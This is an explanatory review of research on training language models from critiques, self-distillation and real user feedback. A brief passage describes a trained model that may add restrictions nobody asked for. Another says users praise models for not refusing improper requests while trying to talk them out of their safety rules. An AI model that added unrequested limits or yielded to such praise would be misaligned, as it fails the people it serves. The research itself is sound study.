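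The explanations made far more difference to the refinements themselves. After training with ordinary rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29 per cent of its training questions. On these questions, it produced a correct refinement 2 per cent of the time when told only that its answer was incorrect, and 36 per cent of the time when given a step-by-step critique. Telling it the correct final answer as well as that its own was incorrect made no difference, which is odd, since the model could have copied the answer it was given.

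Critiques made correct refinements about 17 times as frequent but raised the test average by only two or three points, perhaps partly because most training questions don't need a critique. The way the method uses refinements also matters. When Zhang and colleagues introduced its components one at a time, including one random refinement per group added 0.6 points, choosing better refinements added 0.7, and giving extra weight to their improbable parts added 3.1. This fits with Song and colleagues' decision to drop importance weights, because those weights would reduce the influence of improbable refinements.

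### A judge thirty times the size of the learner

The judge in the experiments by Song and colleagues has 235 billion parameters and the learner has 8 billion. The judge doesn't get a reference answer, so it has to work out what is wrong, and its feedback can include information about the solution. Reducing the feedback to a bare verdict removes both this information and the explanation, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

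Their published examples suggest the problem is real. In a Shortest Path puzzle, the learner answers that the grid is infeasible, and the critique lists every square on the way to the destination. In a problem about the largest possible sum of cubes, the critique identifies an arithmetic error and gives the right total, which is also the final answer. In the library example's terms, these critiques are corrections, which the learner only has to copy.

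In a third example, from Knights and Knaves, the critique suggests testing assumptions but doesn't give the answer. The refinement discusses truth tables and contradictions for several paragraphs, works through none of them, and then lists the correct roles. Its final answer earns full reward, so training would also make the empty reasoning more likely.

On MATH500, the untrained learner scored 37.6 per cent alone and 58.3 per cent after one critique from the judge. After training on the DAPO problems, its first attempts scored 54.8 or 56.7 per cent, slightly below what the untrained model had reached with a critique. On Binary Matrix and Shortest Path, critiques didn't help the untrained learner at all, so it had to learn to use them before they could improve its first attempts.

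Song and colleagues omit two simple controls that would help settle this. One is to use a judge no stronger than the learner, and the other is to train the learner directly on the judge's own solutions. If direct training worked as well, the critiques would just be an indirect way of copying a bigger model.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first control. Their 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 47.1 per cent with critiques from GPT-4o, 46.8 with those from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and 48.0 with those from a 7-billion-parameter model. If the critic's general knowledge explained most of the gain, the small critic should have done worst. But its developers had trained it specifically to criticise reasoning, so it may well have known more about errors in maths than the learner did.

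Qwen3-8B also trained with critiques it wrote of its own answers. It reached 68.1 per cent, compared with 68.3 with the step-by-step critiques in the table and 63.8 with GRPO. This is the best evidence that the recipe can work without a stronger teacher, provided that the model criticises itself without seeing the reference answer. In another test, Qwen3-8B still reached 65.6 per cent by training on refinements from a weaker model that had seen the right final answers. Those answers supplied some outside knowledge, but none came from a more capable model.

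Together, the tests make it unlikely that the learner needs a stronger judge to improve at least somewhat in maths. They don't show how much of the gain on the puzzles, which was much larger, would remain if the judge were the same size as the learner.

### Using critiques as labels

Luo and colleagues control for the judge differently, by using the same model, GPT-5-nano, to write the feedback for their method and supply the scores for GRPO. Their method also uses no refinements. It trains a *feedback-conditional policy*, which is given the feedback first and learns to write the answer that received it. In use, the developer puts praise in the prompt, and the model writes the kind of answer that usually receives such praise.

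If π_ref is the original model and p(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y to prompt x receives feedback c, the ideal policy is

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y).

Suppose a model gives the librarian a notice without a date 90 per cent of the time and a complete one 10 per cent of the time. She calls 80 per cent of the complete notices "clear and complete", and 5 per cent of the undated ones. If the developer asks the model for an answer that is "clear and complete", the share of complete notices rises from 10 to 64 per cent.

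The model learns which feedback goes with bad answers, so it can learn from them without imitating them. The trained model solved 68.5 per cent of MATH500 with praise in the prompt and 17.1 per cent with scathing feedback. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74 per cent of the answers contained code.

Training on a fixed set of answers raised the model's average on five maths tests only from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues then had the model write new answers with praise in its prompt, collected fresh feedback, and trained it again. This raised the average to 38.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. On three tests of general reasoning, the model averaged 47.8 per cent, compared with 47.5 for the best method that trains on scores.

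When the same judge gave both the written feedback and the numerical scores, the written feedback worked about as well as the scores. But the method makes little use of the specific details in a critique. A comment that step 4 divides where it should multiply can label the answer it describes, but the praise in the prompt for a new problem has to be general.

Conciseness is harmless in moderation, but when the requested praise included words such as "concise", the model wrote short answers, earned the praise, and learned to write even shorter ones. Training became unstable until Luo and colleagues removed remarks about length.

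They also tested training on critique prediction alone. With GPT-5-nano's brief comments, this reduced the maths average from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a small gain from a similar method with detailed critiques, from 32.0 to 34.8 per cent on their eight tests. Song and colleagues' success with critique prediction therefore probably depends on detailed critiques and the accompanying reinforcement learning.

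*Text2Grad* converts critiques into numerical rewards and penalties for individual passages instead of the whole answer. These resemble the markings that Kreutzer and colleagues collected from translators, except that they come from written criticism. Song and colleagues object that this reduces the text to much the same numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning. That is true of a critique such as "it omits the date", because the missing words give the method no passage to penalise. However, locating the error accounted for nearly all of the saving in the 10-step calculation, and a reward for each passage can preserve that information. *Text2Grad* also needs no revised answer. Other methods go further by re-scoring every word of the original answer.

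### Mistakes without explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, found that it can be better to leave out explanations of errors, which all these methods assume are helpful. They didn't train any models. They put eight solved maths problems in the prompt, with either right answers only, wrong and right answers side by side, or wrong and right answers with an explanation of each error by GPT-4. Across seven models and four sets of maths problems, the models did best on average with wrong and right answers and no explanation.

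Leaving out the explanations changed Llama 3 70B's accuracy on new problems by between −0.4 and +1.3 points. When the task was to repair a wrong answer, leaving them out raised accuracy on all four sets, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The pattern was different for Command R, which is half the size. On one set of school problems, it solved 63.1 per cent after seeing only right answers, 60.5 per cent with wrong answers added, and 56.7 per cent with explanations as well, so the wrong answers alone lowered its accuracy.

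The models could evidently infer most of the explanations without being given them. When Alazraki and colleagues asked them to explain errors in new answers, human judges rated the explanations about equally highly whether or not the prompt had included example explanations.

This is consistent with the training experiments, because the explanations in the prompt concerned other problems and appeared beside the correct answers. A model given "20 × 4 = 80" beside "400 / 4 = 100" hardly needs a sentence about multiplication. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the model has only its own failed attempt and the critique, so it has nothing to compare its mistake with unless the critique gives the answer away. An editor who has already corrected a draft may therefore add little by explaining the changes, at least when a capable model can infer the reason from the edit. The rise from 2 to 36 per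 cent in correct refinements suggests that explanations matter more when nobody supplies a correct answer.

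## Training experiments that use feedback to re-score the original answer

Fine-tuning on refinements trains the model on a whole second answer, including the parts that have nothing to do with the feedback. In Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves example, those parts were several paragraphs of empty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains on the first answer instead. The model recomputes the probability of each word in that answer with the feedback in its prompt. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without the feedback toward the recomputed ones.

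### Scoring one answer twice

Their example is a request for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, writes a function that returns list(range(1, n + 1)). The feedback is "Don't include n." In Python, range(1, n) stops just before n, so the mistake is the "+ 1".

SDPO uses the same model in two roles. The student has only the request in its prompt, while the *self-teacher* has the request and the feedback. The self-teacher writes nothing. It goes through the student's answer one token (word fragment) at a time and computes how probable each possible next token is, given the feedback and the student's text up to that point. A possible next token v at position t then gets the value

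A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ],

where x is the request, f is the feedback, and y_<t is what the student had written before position t.

Suppose that after "range(1, n" the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket a probability of 0.08. With the feedback in the prompt, these become 0.2 and 0.75. The plus sign's value is then log(0.2/0.9), about −1.5, and the bracket's is log(0.75/0.08), about +2.2. Training makes the plus sign less likely here and the bracket more likely. In most of the rest of the function, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, so the values are close to zero. Hübotter and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the real model, although nobody had shown it a corrected function.

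GRPO would give every token in the function the same advantage, even "def" and "return". At each position, SDPO computes a value for each of the 100 most probable tokens and one more for all the others together, so an answer of 20 tokens yields 2,020 values. Computing these values is much faster than writing a second answer, because the model can process all positions at once.

Unlike *Text2Grad*, the method can also handle missing words. Given the critique "it omits the date", a self-teacher can raise the probability of "on" after "The library reopens", which makes a date more likely.

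### Full information about tokens

SDPO provides full information about tokens only in the sense that it assigns a value, A, to every possible next token. The update has the same form as in Exp3, which multiplies each response's weight by an exponential that depends on its loss. In SDPO, multiplying the student's probability for a token by exp(A) gives exactly the self-teacher's probability.

But all 2,020 values are the model's guesses about which tokens would have been better, not observed losses. The feedback concerns one function, and nobody ran the version without "+ 1". If the model misreads the feedback, many of the values will be wrong in the same direction. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their values are a biased guide to raising the average reward, whereas GRPO's are unbiased but noisy. Sampling more answers reduces noise but doesn't remove bias.

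The values also cover only single steps away from the student's text. If the student picks a slow algorithm in its first line, the self-teacher scores every later token as a continuation of that algorithm and never scores a complete alternative.

### Results on programming problems

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition-style programming problems. A program runs each answer on unit tests and returns a report, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO, and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by the self-teacher reached 42.7 per cent and needed twice as many generated answers per step as SDPO.

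These figures may be a poor guide to performance on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues describe splitting the unit tests rather than the problems, so the model was apparently trained on the same problems used for the final score. Half of the final tests were also available during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods had the same access, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is unfair because that model scored 40.5 per cent without this training.

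The experiments on science and tool use kept the test questions separate. The only feedback was a score, so the self-teacher received a successful answer from the same group. Final accuracy averaged 70.2 per cent for SDPO and 66.6 per cent for GRPO, although GRPO was ahead in three of the ten combinations of task and model.

The best evidence that error reports can teach something by themselves comes from nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. For each, the chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts was below 3 per cent. SDPO trained the model on one problem at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. GRPO can't learn anything here until the first success. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling without training and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The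 sample is very small, and it excludes problems that none of the three methods solved. Still, on most of the hard problems the self-teacher couldn't write a correct answer at the start, so its scores for the original answers were useful even when it couldn't solve the problem itself.

### The content of feedback and the spread of credit

SDPO could beat GRPO because it uses the content of the feedback or because it gives each token its own value. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged all the values in an answer and applied the average to every token, just as GRPO applies one advantage to every token. This version still clearly beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even when reduced to one number per answer. A version that valued only the most probable token at each position did better, and the full version did best. Hübotter and colleagues plot these results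 but don't give exact figures.

In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, reducing a correction to one number per sentence didn't worsen the scores. In programming, the detail in the feedback mattered, perhaps because one wrong token can make an otherwise correct program fail.

SDPO also needs a model that can interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better with the newer Qwen3-0.6B. Its lead grew with model size up to 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Mixing the two methods' training signals, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's, helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

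Most of the feedback in these experiments was program output rather than critiques. An interpreter that reports a division by zero on line 73 is almost certainly right. But the report doesn't cover style or what the user wanted, and the model often has to work out why the divisor was zero. The results therefore don't show how well SDPO works with feedback that is vague, mistaken or a matter of taste. Hübotter and colleagues leave open-ended writing for later work, and other experiments have since applied the method to messages from real users.

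### Anchoring on the first attempt

The self-teacher's prompt can contain program output, a correct answer from the same group, or both. Hübotter and colleagues compared these options over 60 training steps and also tried adding the student's first attempt. The table shows how the self-teacher performed when it wrote new answers before training, and how accurate the student was after training. "Repeated outcome" means the new answer produced the same program output as the first attempt.

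| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy | Repeated outcome | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| Correct answer from the group | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the first attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Adding the first attempt to the self-teacher's prompt tripled the share of repeated outcomes and cut the trained student's accuracy by 3.8 points. The student's answers also became much less varied. The self-teacher scores that same attempt, and a copy in the prompt raises the probability it assigns to the text, including any mistakes.

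With only program output as feedback, the student reached 39.9 per cent, no better than GRPO's 41.2 after 80 steps. SDPO's advantage on this benchmark therefore depended on also showing the self-teacher correct answers. The model wrote these answers itself, but they work more like corrections than critiques. The standard prompt includes program output only if no answer in the group is correct, so the two kinds of feedback cover different problems, which probably explains why they work so well together.

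### Information that the student never sees

Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt but not the student's is called *privileged information*. In 2026 several groups argued that it can teach the student the wrong behavior. Suppose the librarian's edit adds a phone number that her request didn't contain. With the edit in its prompt, the self-teacher gives each digit a high probability, and training moves the student towards the same digits. The student learns to include a phone number, so when another library asks for a notice without giving its number, the student makes one up.

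Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found something similar in a model whose self-teacher had seen worked solutions to reasoning problems. One of the model's answers included the line "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such mentions of an unseen solution became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

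They explain this with an argument from information theory. Let R be the privileged information, X the prompt, Y_t the next token, and Y_<t the text so far. The student can't see R, so the best it can do is match the self-teacher's probabilities averaged over every R that might accompany the prompt. Yang and colleagues prove that

L = L* + I(Y_t; R | X, Y_<t),

where L is the loss that training minimises and L* is the loss measured against that average. The last term is the *mutual information*, which measures how much R reveals about the next token to someone who already has the prompt and the text so far. Nothing the student learns can reduce it.

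Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, one that starts with algebra and one that starts with a diagram. The self-teacher starts with algebra 90 per cent of the time when its prompt contains the first solution, and 10 per cent of the time when it contains the second. The best possible student starts with algebra half the time, but it still has a loss of 0.53 bits, and every training example pulls it towards one solution or the other.

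This doesn't prove that the student gets worse. The mutual information is a constant, so it has no effect on the average update, and the pulls in the two directions cancel out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that in a real training run the cancellation is imperfect and the errors build up. A more direct explanation may be that, if each problem in the training data comes with a single reference solution, the model can lower its loss by memorising which solution goes with which problem, which doesn't help on new problems.

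The value A_t(v) has a related weakness. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, discusses work by Shen and colleagues, who point out that A_t(v) is the pointwise version of the same mutual information. The student can learn from feedback only if the feedback changes some probabilities. But a token can have a negative value either because it is wrong or because it is useful only to someone who hasn't seen the answer, and SDPO reduces the token's probability in both cases.

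### Fewer words of doubt

Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often fall into the second group. A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives these words a low probability. A model without the solution can use them to begin a check or a change of approach that corrects its answer.

According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues measured relative losses of up to 17 per cent on five thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The same information helped ordinary instruction-following models. These losses suggest that short answers, which Hübotter and colleagues count among SDPO's strengths, may not always be an advantage. SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated itself and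 got the answer wrong, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in one-seventh of the length. Dropping words of doubt evidently helps when the doubts don't improve the reasoning.

Self-distillation can also make answers too alike, a problem researchers call *collapse*, even when it raises average accuracy. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in which self-distillation raised average single-attempt accuracy from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent.

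In *MASS*, Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026) found that plain self-distillation from full solutions raised four models' average accuracy on three maths competitions by 1.5 to 4.2 points. They too saw fewer words of doubt as training went on, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. Some of the disagreement with studies that found a loss may therefore come from when the researchers stopped training or which checkpoint they reported.

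Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, also report gains after the privileged information is removed. They trained tool-using agents with a stronger model's actions in the self-teacher's prompt, then tested them without those actions. Their main method, which trains the self-teacher and the student together, consistently beat supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. A version that was closer to SDPO and also used rewards beat that baseline in some cases. The agents may still have learned some shortcuts, but not enough to cancel the gains.

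### Whether the values fall on the mistakes

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, checked whether a self-teacher's values are concentrated where the reasoning goes wrong. They collected wrong answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles and maths problems. One language model marked the errors, and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both had to agree. For the Olmo-3 models' answers, Claude Sonnet 5 also marked the errors, so GPT-5.2 was the only independent judge. They then compared the 20 tokens after the first error with passages after correct sentences in the same answer.

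The table gives two of their settings. "Reaction" measures how much more the privileged information changes the probabilities after the error than elsewhere, so positive is better. "Correction" measures the change in the probability of the student's own words, so negative is better. Both are in standard deviations of the signal in the correct passages, and zero means the error made no difference.

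| In the self-teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles: reaction | Correction | Olmo-3-32B-Think, hardest maths: reaction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.62 |
| Model's own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.40 | −0.42 |

The self-teacher hardly reacted to the errors when its prompt contained the reference solution, but it did react when given a critique. All the critics had seen the same reference solution, so any other facts a critique added about the problem had to come from the critic itself. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake means comparing an answer with the solution step by step, and that a model does this when it writes a critique but not when it only computes probabilities.

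Each critique quoted a faulty passage and gave a reason. The quotation mattered most for directing the reaction to the right place, and the reason for changing the student's words. On the puzzles, removing the reason weakened the correction from −0.62 to −0.16.

Critiques also made the self-teacher more likely to express doubt after errors than after correct sentences. In the puzzles, words such as "wait" and "but" became the most probable choice for 23.9 per cent of the tokens examined after errors and 7.7 per cent after correct sentences. When the self-teacher had read the reference solution instead, the figure was 4.9 per cent after both. A self-teacher that has read a critique may therefore avoid some of the overconfidence that comes from reading only the solution.

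Critiques had less of an advantage in training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with 4 to 8 people and tested it on puzzles with 9 to 11. It solved 50.9 per cent after GRPO alone. Adding a signal based on critiques raised this by 5.5 points, and adding one based on reference solutions raised it by 5.8. Using both brought accuracy to 60.6 per cent, or 59.3 per cent when the model wrote the critiques itself. Solutions helped just as much as critiques, even though their signal had not fallen on the first mistake when tested in the other models, so a signal apparently doesn't need to do that to be useful.

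The critics had access to the solution, which limits what these results show about critiques. In one published example, the student gives the wrong value for a quantity in complex analysis, and GPT-5.2's critique ends by stating the right one, so part of the critique is a correction. The same was true of the large judge's critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments.

Robert and Qader describe a related comparison by Kara and Ersoy, whose critic copied the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This "aligned critique" is closer to an edit. With it in the self-teacher's prompt, the trained model scored 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The reference solution changed probabilities throughout the answer, including at correct tokens, while the edit changed them mainly at the wrong ones.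 For this kind of training, correcting the wrong steps in the student's answer may help more than writing a better answer from scratch.

### Repairs

Yang and colleagues use the reward to set the direction of each update and the self-teacher only to set its size. All the tokens in a right answer become more probable, and all those in a wrong answer become less probable, by amounts that depend on the log ratio. The student is therefore never pushed towards a token just because it appears in the solution. In their tests on problems with images, this method was more accurate after 200 steps than GRPO was after 400. However, when every answer in a group fails, the reward gives no direction, so the method loses the ability to learn before the first success, which was a large part of the case for using feedback.

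Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, follow the self-teacher less closely where it differs more from the student. They train towards a mixture proportional to

π_teacher^(1−α) × π_student^α,

where α rises with the difference between the two sets of probabilities. On science questions, this improved accuracy over SDPO and GRPO by up to 4.2 per cent, and the model's choices stayed more varied than under SDPO. The weakness is that the probabilities also differ most where the student has made a clear mistake. In the Python example, an α of 0.5 would give the mistaken plus sign a target probability of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 under the self-teacher alone. The model would still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

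Liu and colleagues average several self-teachers, each of which sees the reference solution with different parts hidden. This approximates the average over possible solutions in Yang and colleagues' argument without having to collect several solutions. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 61.2 per cent before training, 62.7 after plain self-distillation, 65.3 with Yang and colleagues' fix, and 67.7 with averaging. The order was the same for the other three models. The model trained with averaging also kept more of its expressions of doubt. However, the averages are still biased towards the reference's approach, because hiding parts of an algebraic solution, for example, doesn't turn it into one that uses a diagram.

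### How much of the solution to reveal

Robert and Qader suggest that privileged information becomes riskier the more of the solution it presupposes, though they call this ranking only partly supported. The table below lists the main kinds roughly by how much of the solution they reveal, from most to least. The results come from different models and tasks, so the table can't show which kind works best.

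| In the self-teacher's prompt | What it gives away | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | Every step and the answer | Gains of 1.5 to 4.2 points on four models, but relative losses of up to 17% on thinking models |
| Final answer | The result without the steps | Almost no change in self-distillation |
| First half of a solution | The approach and the early steps | Over 20% fewer shortcuts when this anchors the training target |
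| Critique written with the solution in view | Where the error is, and often the right step | 5.5 points more than GRPO on larger puzzles |
| Plan or hints | The steps, but not their results | 71.3 on a knowledge test, against 63.0 with no extra information (larger model as teacher) |
| Rubric | What a good answer must contain | More varied answers, but little gain in accuracy |
| Program output | What went wrong in one run | 39.9% on LiveCodeBench alone, 48.3% together with correct answers |

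In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on three sets of tasks for tool-using agents. Full records of a successful attempt usually worked better than summaries, checklists or other hints. Including what the environment returned after each action often made the records more effective for models without long reasoning. The thinking model benefited less consistently, and extra detail sometimes made it worse. The best hints were generally those that analysed mistakes and described reusable strategies.

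It is also hard to predict which information will improve the student from how much it helps the self-teacher. In the comparison by Hübotter and colleagues, the self-teacher was almost equally accurate with correct answers alone and with correct answers plus program output, but the trained students differed by 5.7 points. Zou and colleagues found that a self-teacher's success rate could be negatively correlated with the student's later performance. On one set of tasks, the self-teacher could copy the last action from the record without going through the steps that led to it. A measure of how strongly the information suppressed the student's words at known errors was positively correlated with later performance in all nine combinations of model and task, though only weakly in some.

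Robert and Qader instead propose judging feedback by whether the student could work out the information for itself when it is used. This would help explain why records of an agent's surroundings are useful even though they reveal so much, since the agent can make the same observations when it acts. The result also depends on the student, because a strong model can derive a solution that a weak one could only memorise. In the librarian's notice, a comment about the missing date is safe because the date is in her request, but an edit that adds a phone number is safe only if the model can look the number up.

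## Feedback found in real conversations and editing logs

People also give feedback while using language models, usually without intending to train them. A librarian who asks a model for a notice and gets one without a date may point out the omission, rephrase her request, or add the date herself. The developer pays nothing for this feedback, and it concerns a task that someone wanted done. But users decide whether to respond and which errors to mention, so their feedback is a skewed sample of the model's mistakes.

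### How often users object

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for spontaneous feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in which the user wrote more than once. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. The table shows all 101 instances of feedback in those 77 conversations.

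| What the user does | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for clarification or a missing detail | 24 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | 18 |
| Points out an error without saying how to fix it | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | 9 |

About a third of these conversations contained feedback, but two thirds of the million ended after a single answer, so they could not contain any. If the same rate holds for all the longer conversations, about 115 in every 1,000 conversations overall contain feedback. A language model extracted 173,859 instances of feedback from the full collection, but on the hand-labelled conversations only 43 per cent of the instances it found were correct, and it missed 42 per cent of the real ones.

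Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report much higher rates in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages, but these came from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The rates also depend on the definition, which counts a request for more detail as negative feedback. Many messages late in a long conversation fit that description.

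### Silence and unedited drafts

Users leave many errors unmentioned. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier annotation of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, which found 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. Even if each instance concerned a different error, 37 errors received no feedback.

Suppose 100 people ask a model to write a notice. Eighty get a good one and leave without replying, 20 get a bad one, and 10 of those 20 complain. A developer who counts only the replies sees only complaints, while one who treats silence as approval concludes that 90 of the notices were good. Satisfied users have less reason to stay, which could also explain why Liu and colleagues found so much negative feedback late in conversations. Complaints could become more common even if the answers don't get worse.

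Praise is rare and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewards every praised answer would reward some of these answers.

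Chat logs don't record what users do with a text afterwards. If a user leaves a draft unedited, they may have approved it, overlooked a wrong date, or corrected it later in a word processor. The log shows an edit distance of 0 in all three cases, so a method that learns from edit distance would treat all three drafts as perfect.

Accepted code suggestions have the same problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that should delete only inactive accounts but lacks the condition that restricts it to those accounts. A programmer who doesn't notice the omission will accept the command, and it will delete every account. To find out how often this happens, a developer would have to pay someone to check a random sample of the drafts and suggestions that users left unchanged.

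### Corrections, new wishes and changes of mind

A complaint doesn't always mean that the answer was wrong. If the librarian's request included the date, "you left out the date" is a correction. "Make it more playful" adds a wish she hadn't mentioned, and "actually, we reopen on Tuesday" changes the information she gave earlier. If a model learns from the last message that its original date was a mistake, it learns something false, because that date matched her request.

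In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to label whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request. It labelled 47.9 per cent as applying to everyone, and a human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its labels. One excluded piece of feedback came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. If the 47.9 per cent share also held in LMSYS, only about 55 in every 1,000 conversations would contain feedback that should change the model's answers for everyone. This estimate is rough because it combines two collections and ignores the few conversations with only praise.

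In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the first follow-up message for 13,866 tasks in WildFB, a set of feedback taken from WildChat, to see whether a model could act on it. A language model judged that 73 per cent of the messages concerned the answer, but only 50 per cent also showed what was wrong, were specific, and could be acted on. WildFB is already a selection of feedback, so the share among all follow-up messages is probably lower.

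The figure was 97 per cent for messages from a simulated user in another dataset. Matching the two datasets by type of task hardly narrowed the gap. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a model can learn from real users.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. A human judge compared the fine-tuned version of the largest model, Mistral 7B, with the original and preferred it in 77 of 100 comparisons. But the original had only been trained to predict text, so fine-tuning on almost any set of conversations would have made it a better assistant.

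One experiment compared two copies of the same model, one trained on answers that users had praised and the other on an equal number of randomly chosen conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the copy trained on praised answers beat the original model 78 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on random conversations beat it 75 per cent of the time. With two other automatic judges, the difference was 4 and 6 points. Most of the apparent benefit of the feedback therefore came from training on conversations of any kind.

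Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback, one with the user's complaint in the prompt and one without it. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set, using conversations from two sources, which gave four comparisons on each benchmark. Training on the answers written with the complaint led to higher scores in three comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it led to lower scores in all four, in one case 31.8 instead of 51.7.

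One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. For example, a model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request could learn to add restrictions that nobody asked for.

A comparison of the new LMSYS answers supports the same conclusion. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48 per cent of the time when it was given the complaint, but 19 per cent of the time when it was given only the original request.

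The 2026 paper by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is partly a reply to these results. After removing complaints that shouldn't apply to everyone, they had models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the users' feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue 89 per cent of the time with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

These numbers are almost bound to favour feedback, because a revision counted as successful if it followed the feedback. A model judged whether it did, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

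Their test with artificial errors is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96 per cent of these errors with feedback and 86 per cent without it. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model that compared the two revisions chose the correct one only 55 per cent of the time, with ties counted as misses. For revisions by Qwen3-8B, the figure was 81 per cent.

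Automatic judges can therefore miss the improvements that a model needed the user's help to make. This could explain some of the poor results that Liu and colleagues report, since a reward model compared their answers and GPT-4 scored both benchmarks. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train a model on them, so they haven't shown that the losses on WildBench were due to measurement error.

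### Training on the next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the self-distillation method SDPO. They put the user's next message in the self-teacher's prompt and describe it there as a future message that should guide the answer. This requires neither a rewritten answer nor a label for the feedback.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted one word. Training on this objection makes the extra words less likely.

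The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. About 6,000 of these had no follow-up message, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes. A second experiment used 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations to train Qwen3-8B.

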